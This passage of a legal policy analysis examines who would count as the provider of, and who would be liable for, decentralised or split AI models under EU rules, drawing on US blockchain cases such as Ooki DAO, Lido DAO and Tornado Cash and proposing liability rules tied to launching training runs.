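The one-third compute threshold makes sense for harmless adaptations, which would otherwise create a lot of paperwork. It works less well for dangerous ones, because training away a model's safeguards takes very little compute. The European Commission could argue that such a change significantly alters the model's risk, which is the underlying test, and that the threshold is only indicative. But its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. A developer who relied on that answer would have a good defence. Even a provider's duties, for a model of this size, concern documents and copyright, so they would not stop the release of a version without safeguards.

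#### A split model with no company behind it

The third case is a network like the one Long proposes, in which many participants each hold a piece of the model and sell access to it. Pluralis's own test run differs because the company coordinated it. Pluralis-8B is also less than a third of the size at which the Commission expects a model to be general-purpose.

If no company coordinates the network, there are at least three candidates for the provider:

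- **Whoever started the run.** This person chose the design and the data, and so developed the model in the ordinary sense. But they may have left before anyone in the EU could use it, in which case they might deny having placed it on the market.
- **The participants as a group.** The definition covers any "other body", and the Commission accepts that a consortium can be a provider. Collecting a fine would then depend on whether national law lets the authorities pursue the group's members or its funds.
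- **The company that brings the model to European customers.** Normally a company that builds someone else's model into a product is responsible only for the product. The exception is when the model's developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU market. The company that uses the model there then becomes its provider.

The exception could backfire on a network that tried to avoid the Act by forbidding European use in its terms. The first company to ignore those terms would become the provider, which would give the Commission a specific company to contact.

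The open-source exemption would not apply to the network, because the weights are secret and access costs money, so someone would have to keep the documentation and appoint a representative. The Commission would probably start with any company that sells access under its own brand, since that company would have an address, customers and money.

| Case | Most likely provider | Duties under the EU rules | How certain |
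|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | Copyright policy and training-data summary | Fairly certain; the consortium example needs some stretching |
| A third party's fine-tuned version | The third party does not become one | None as a model provider | Certain on the compute criterion, less so if the change removes safeguards |
| A split model with no company | The participants as a group, the run's creator or the company that sells access | All the basic duties, with no open-source exemption | Very uncertain |

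The Commission's guidelines leave other laws to determine who must compensate people a model harms, so being the provider doesn't settle the question. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

### How American courts have treated blockchain systems

Four American cases show how judges deal with the claim that a system runs itself. They concern finance, not AI, and are not binding in Europe, but a court deciding who is legally responsible for a decentralised model would face many of the same arguments.

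#### CFTC v. Ooki DAO

Two founders ran a trading platform through a company called bZeroX. In 2021 they transferred control to a decentralised autonomous organisation, later named Ooki DAO, and told members that the change would protect the platform from regulators. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) fined the company and its founders $250,000 in a settlement and sued the DAO for offering illegal trades.

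The DAO had no address, so the CFTC delivered the lawsuit through a help chat on the website and a post on the members' forum. In December 2022 a federal judge in California accepted this as valid service, because members clearly knew about the case and were discussing it online. He held that the DAO was an unincorporated association that could be sued. Under California law, an unincorporated association is a group that has a common purpose and acts under a common name, in circumstances where fairness requires treating it as a legal entity.

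Nobody appeared to defend the DAO. In June 2023 the court ordered it to pay $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered its website to close. The order also covered companies that provided the site's hosting or domain name.

Bittensor and similar networks also have a name, a shared purpose and public forums, so a court could probably treat one as an association and allow it to be sued in the same way. The ruling is a weaker precedent on other points because the DAO did not defend itself. The court also did not order individual token holders to pay.

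#### Samuels v. Lido DAO

Lido lets people pool cryptocurrency to earn rewards. Andrew Samuels bought its tokens on an exchange, lost money and sued the DAO and four large investors over the sale of unregistered securities. In November 2024 another federal judge in California ruled that, on the facts alleged, Lido DAO was a general partnership. Because people ran Lido and made decisions for it, he rejected the idea that it was only software.

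A general partnership exists when two or more people carry on a business for profit as co-owners, even if they never meant to form one. Each partner is personally liable for the partnership's debts. If ten partners owe $5 million and the business has nothing left, the creditor can collect the full amount from the one who can pay. In the Lido case, the judge let the claims proceed against three investment firms (Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly) that had allegedly taken part in running the business. He dismissed the claims against a fourth, Robot Ventures, because the complaint alleged little more than an investment. He decided only that the remaining claims were plausible and did not hold anyone liable.

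This case may be the most important of the four for a network that sells access to a jointly owned model. Long's participants would own the model together and share its revenue, which is close to the definition of a partnership. Covenant's peers have a better defence because they earned tokens for work. Californian law presumes that someone who shares in a business's profits is a partner, but it makes an exception for payment for services. A non-profit collaboration like BLOOM would not be a partnership.

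#### Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury

Tornado Cash is a service that mixes many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't trace a payment. It runs on smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain. In 2020, more than 1,000 volunteers took part in a procedure that permanently removed anyone's ability to change the main contracts. In 2022, the US Treasury Department sanctioned the service because North Korean hackers had used it, and six users sued the department.

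The sanctions law lets the government block foreign "property". In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that the unchangeable contracts were not property, because nobody could own them or keep others from using them. It distinguished them from contracts that someone could still change, and left it to Congress to update the law. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. In April the trial court declared the sanctions unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing them.

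Published weights resemble the unchangeable contracts in that nobody can keep others from using them, so a government might have trouble sanctioning the weights themselves under this law. A network in the middle of a training run is different because people change the model every few minutes and can refuse to continue. A split model is also different because its holders can exclude customers. The decision protects the software but not the people who wrote it or still run services around it.

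#### The prosecution of Roman Storm

Storm was one of the developers of Tornado Cash. Prosecutors charged him in 2023, arguing that he and his partners made money from the service and still ran the website through which most people used it. Before the trial, Judge Katherine Polk Failla rejected his argument that a money-transmitting business must control its users' money.

In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jury could not agree on the two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions. CVJ.CH's *Tornado Cash* reports that a second trial on those charges, which together carry up to 40 years, will begin on 26 April 2027. The judge had still not ruled on Storm's request to set aside the conviction after hearing it in April 2026.

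The case shows that giving up control of the code doesn't necessarily protect someone who keeps operating a service around it. An AI developer who published weights and had no further role would be in a stronger legal position than one who also ran the website that sold access. The comparison is limited because moving money for others without a licence is itself a crime, whereas training or serving a model generally isn't.

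Courts have less trouble when they can identify an operator. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that a different appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran another mixing service. The parties disputed, among other things, whether the evidence linked him to the service, but they did not dispute that someone was running it.

### Which parties the law can reach

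A decentralised model depends on several groups of people and companies, and the law could approach any of them.

| Party | What it can change | How easy it is to find | Main objection to holding it responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core developers | Code, data, schedule and first release | Usually easy | They may have given up control |
| Validators | Which updates count and who earns money | Large ones are often known companies | A good score doesn't show that a model is safe |
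| Large token holders | Votes, or the network's income | Balances are public, names often aren't | Owning tokens may give no say over the model |
| Hosts | Access to the copies they run | Easy | They control only their own copies |
| Payment services | Whether money reaches participants | Easy | Cutting off income turns nothing off and can hurt lawful users |
| Hardware owners | Their own machines | Hard when there are many | Each does little and may decide nothing |

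Core developers are the natural first candidates for legal responsibility because they know most about the model and make the choices that affect its safety, such as what data to train it on and whether anyone tests it before release. They can also act before the weights spread. Their responsibility should shrink once they have truly handed over control, but a court would want to know who received that control.

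Validators have real power over a training run while it lasts, so it would be reasonable to require the validator that selects the updates to stop after receiving an official order. Punishing it for failing to notice a backdoor would be less reasonable, because it has no test for one.

Existing criminal law may also be a poor fit for conduct inside these networks. Prosecutors accused two brothers of using their Ethereum validators to trick automated traders out of $25 million in 12 seconds. In November 2026 a judge ruled that the government had not shown that the brothers used lies or deception (Villani, 2026, *MIT Brothers Beat 'First Of Its Kind' $25M Crypto Heist Case*). A peer that earned tokens by exploiting a scoring rule might make the same defence, so an AI network shouldn't rely on fraud law to keep its participants honest.

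Holding many tokens is a poor test of legal responsibility by itself, since even a very large holding of TAO carries no vote on Bittensor's software. The Lido ruling sensibly let the case proceed against the investors who allegedly helped run the business and dismissed the claims against the one who had only put in money.

Hosts and payment services are the easiest to reach, and the Ooki order shows that a court can direct a hosting company to act even if it did nothing wrong. Holding them liable for a customer's misuse is harder. CVJ.CH describes a unanimous Supreme Court decision from March 2026 that an internet provider was not liable for its customers' copyright infringement merely because it knew about it. The provider would have to intend the infringement, for example by encouraging it or tailoring its service to it. The ruling concerned copyright, but a cloud company accused of hosting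 a misused model would surely cite it, and so might a peer whose chips had run one.

### Deterrence and the risk to volunteers

There is a good case for holding participants responsible as a group. If a network with no company behind it had no legal duties, companies would have a reason to become networks on paper while the same people kept making the decisions. Ooki's founders openly advertised that advantage. Shared liability also gives wealthy participants a reason to find out what a network is training and to leave if they object to it.

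Broad liability is most likely to deter the people with the least control over the system. An investment firm can take part through a limited company and hire lawyers. An individual who lends a graphics card puts personal savings at risk and can't inspect the finished model, especially if the model is split into pieces. Broad liability could therefore leave a network to large companies and people who hide their identities, which would make it less decentralised and harder to regulate.

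Liability can also discourage people from taking part in governance. In the Ooki case, the CFTC defined the DAO's members as the token holders who had voted. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, partly because she thought this definition would have that effect. In an AI network, the same definition would expose someone who voted for stricter safety tests to liability, but not someone who collected income without ever voting. A fairer rule would base liability on what a participant voted for, or at least protect people who voted to pause a run.

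One possible solution is to tie responsibility to control, as American lawmakers have tried to do for blockchains. The CLARITY Act, a bill on cryptocurrency markets, would have exempted "non-controlling" developers from some financial regulation. CoinGape's *President Trump Agrees to CLARITY Act Ethics Provisions in Final Text* reports that the final version protected them only in civil matters and no longer covered prosecutions like Storm's. The bill failed in the Senate on 15 September 2026, with 50 of the 60 votes it needed, according to National Law Review's *Senate Fails to Advance CLARITY Act*.

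Exempting people who lack control over an AI system rewards developers for giving up their ability to intervene, when a safety law should encourage them to keep it. A team could avoid responsibility by deliberately building a model nobody could stop, while a team that kept a way to stop its model would be responsible for it.

Lawmakers could avoid this by fixing responsibility at the start of a run, when somebody still chooses the design and invites others to join. Existing laws contain parts of such a rule. California's definition covers whoever initiates the training, and the EU requires notice before training ends if a developer can foresee passing 10²⁵ FLOP. A law could add that anyone who launches a run above a certain size must name a responsible person and keep a working way to stop the run until someone else formally accepts both duties. Launching without meeting these requirements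 would be an offence, whatever control the developer had afterwards. An anonymous developer could still ignore the rule, but cloud companies and payment services could refuse to serve a large run with no named responsible person.

Volunteers need a different rule. A hardware owner could be liable only for staying connected after receiving a specific order from an authority to disconnect. This would be far easier to justify than punishing people for joining. It could still be effective, because the authority would need to reach only the holders of one piece to stop a split model, provided nobody had kept a spare copy.
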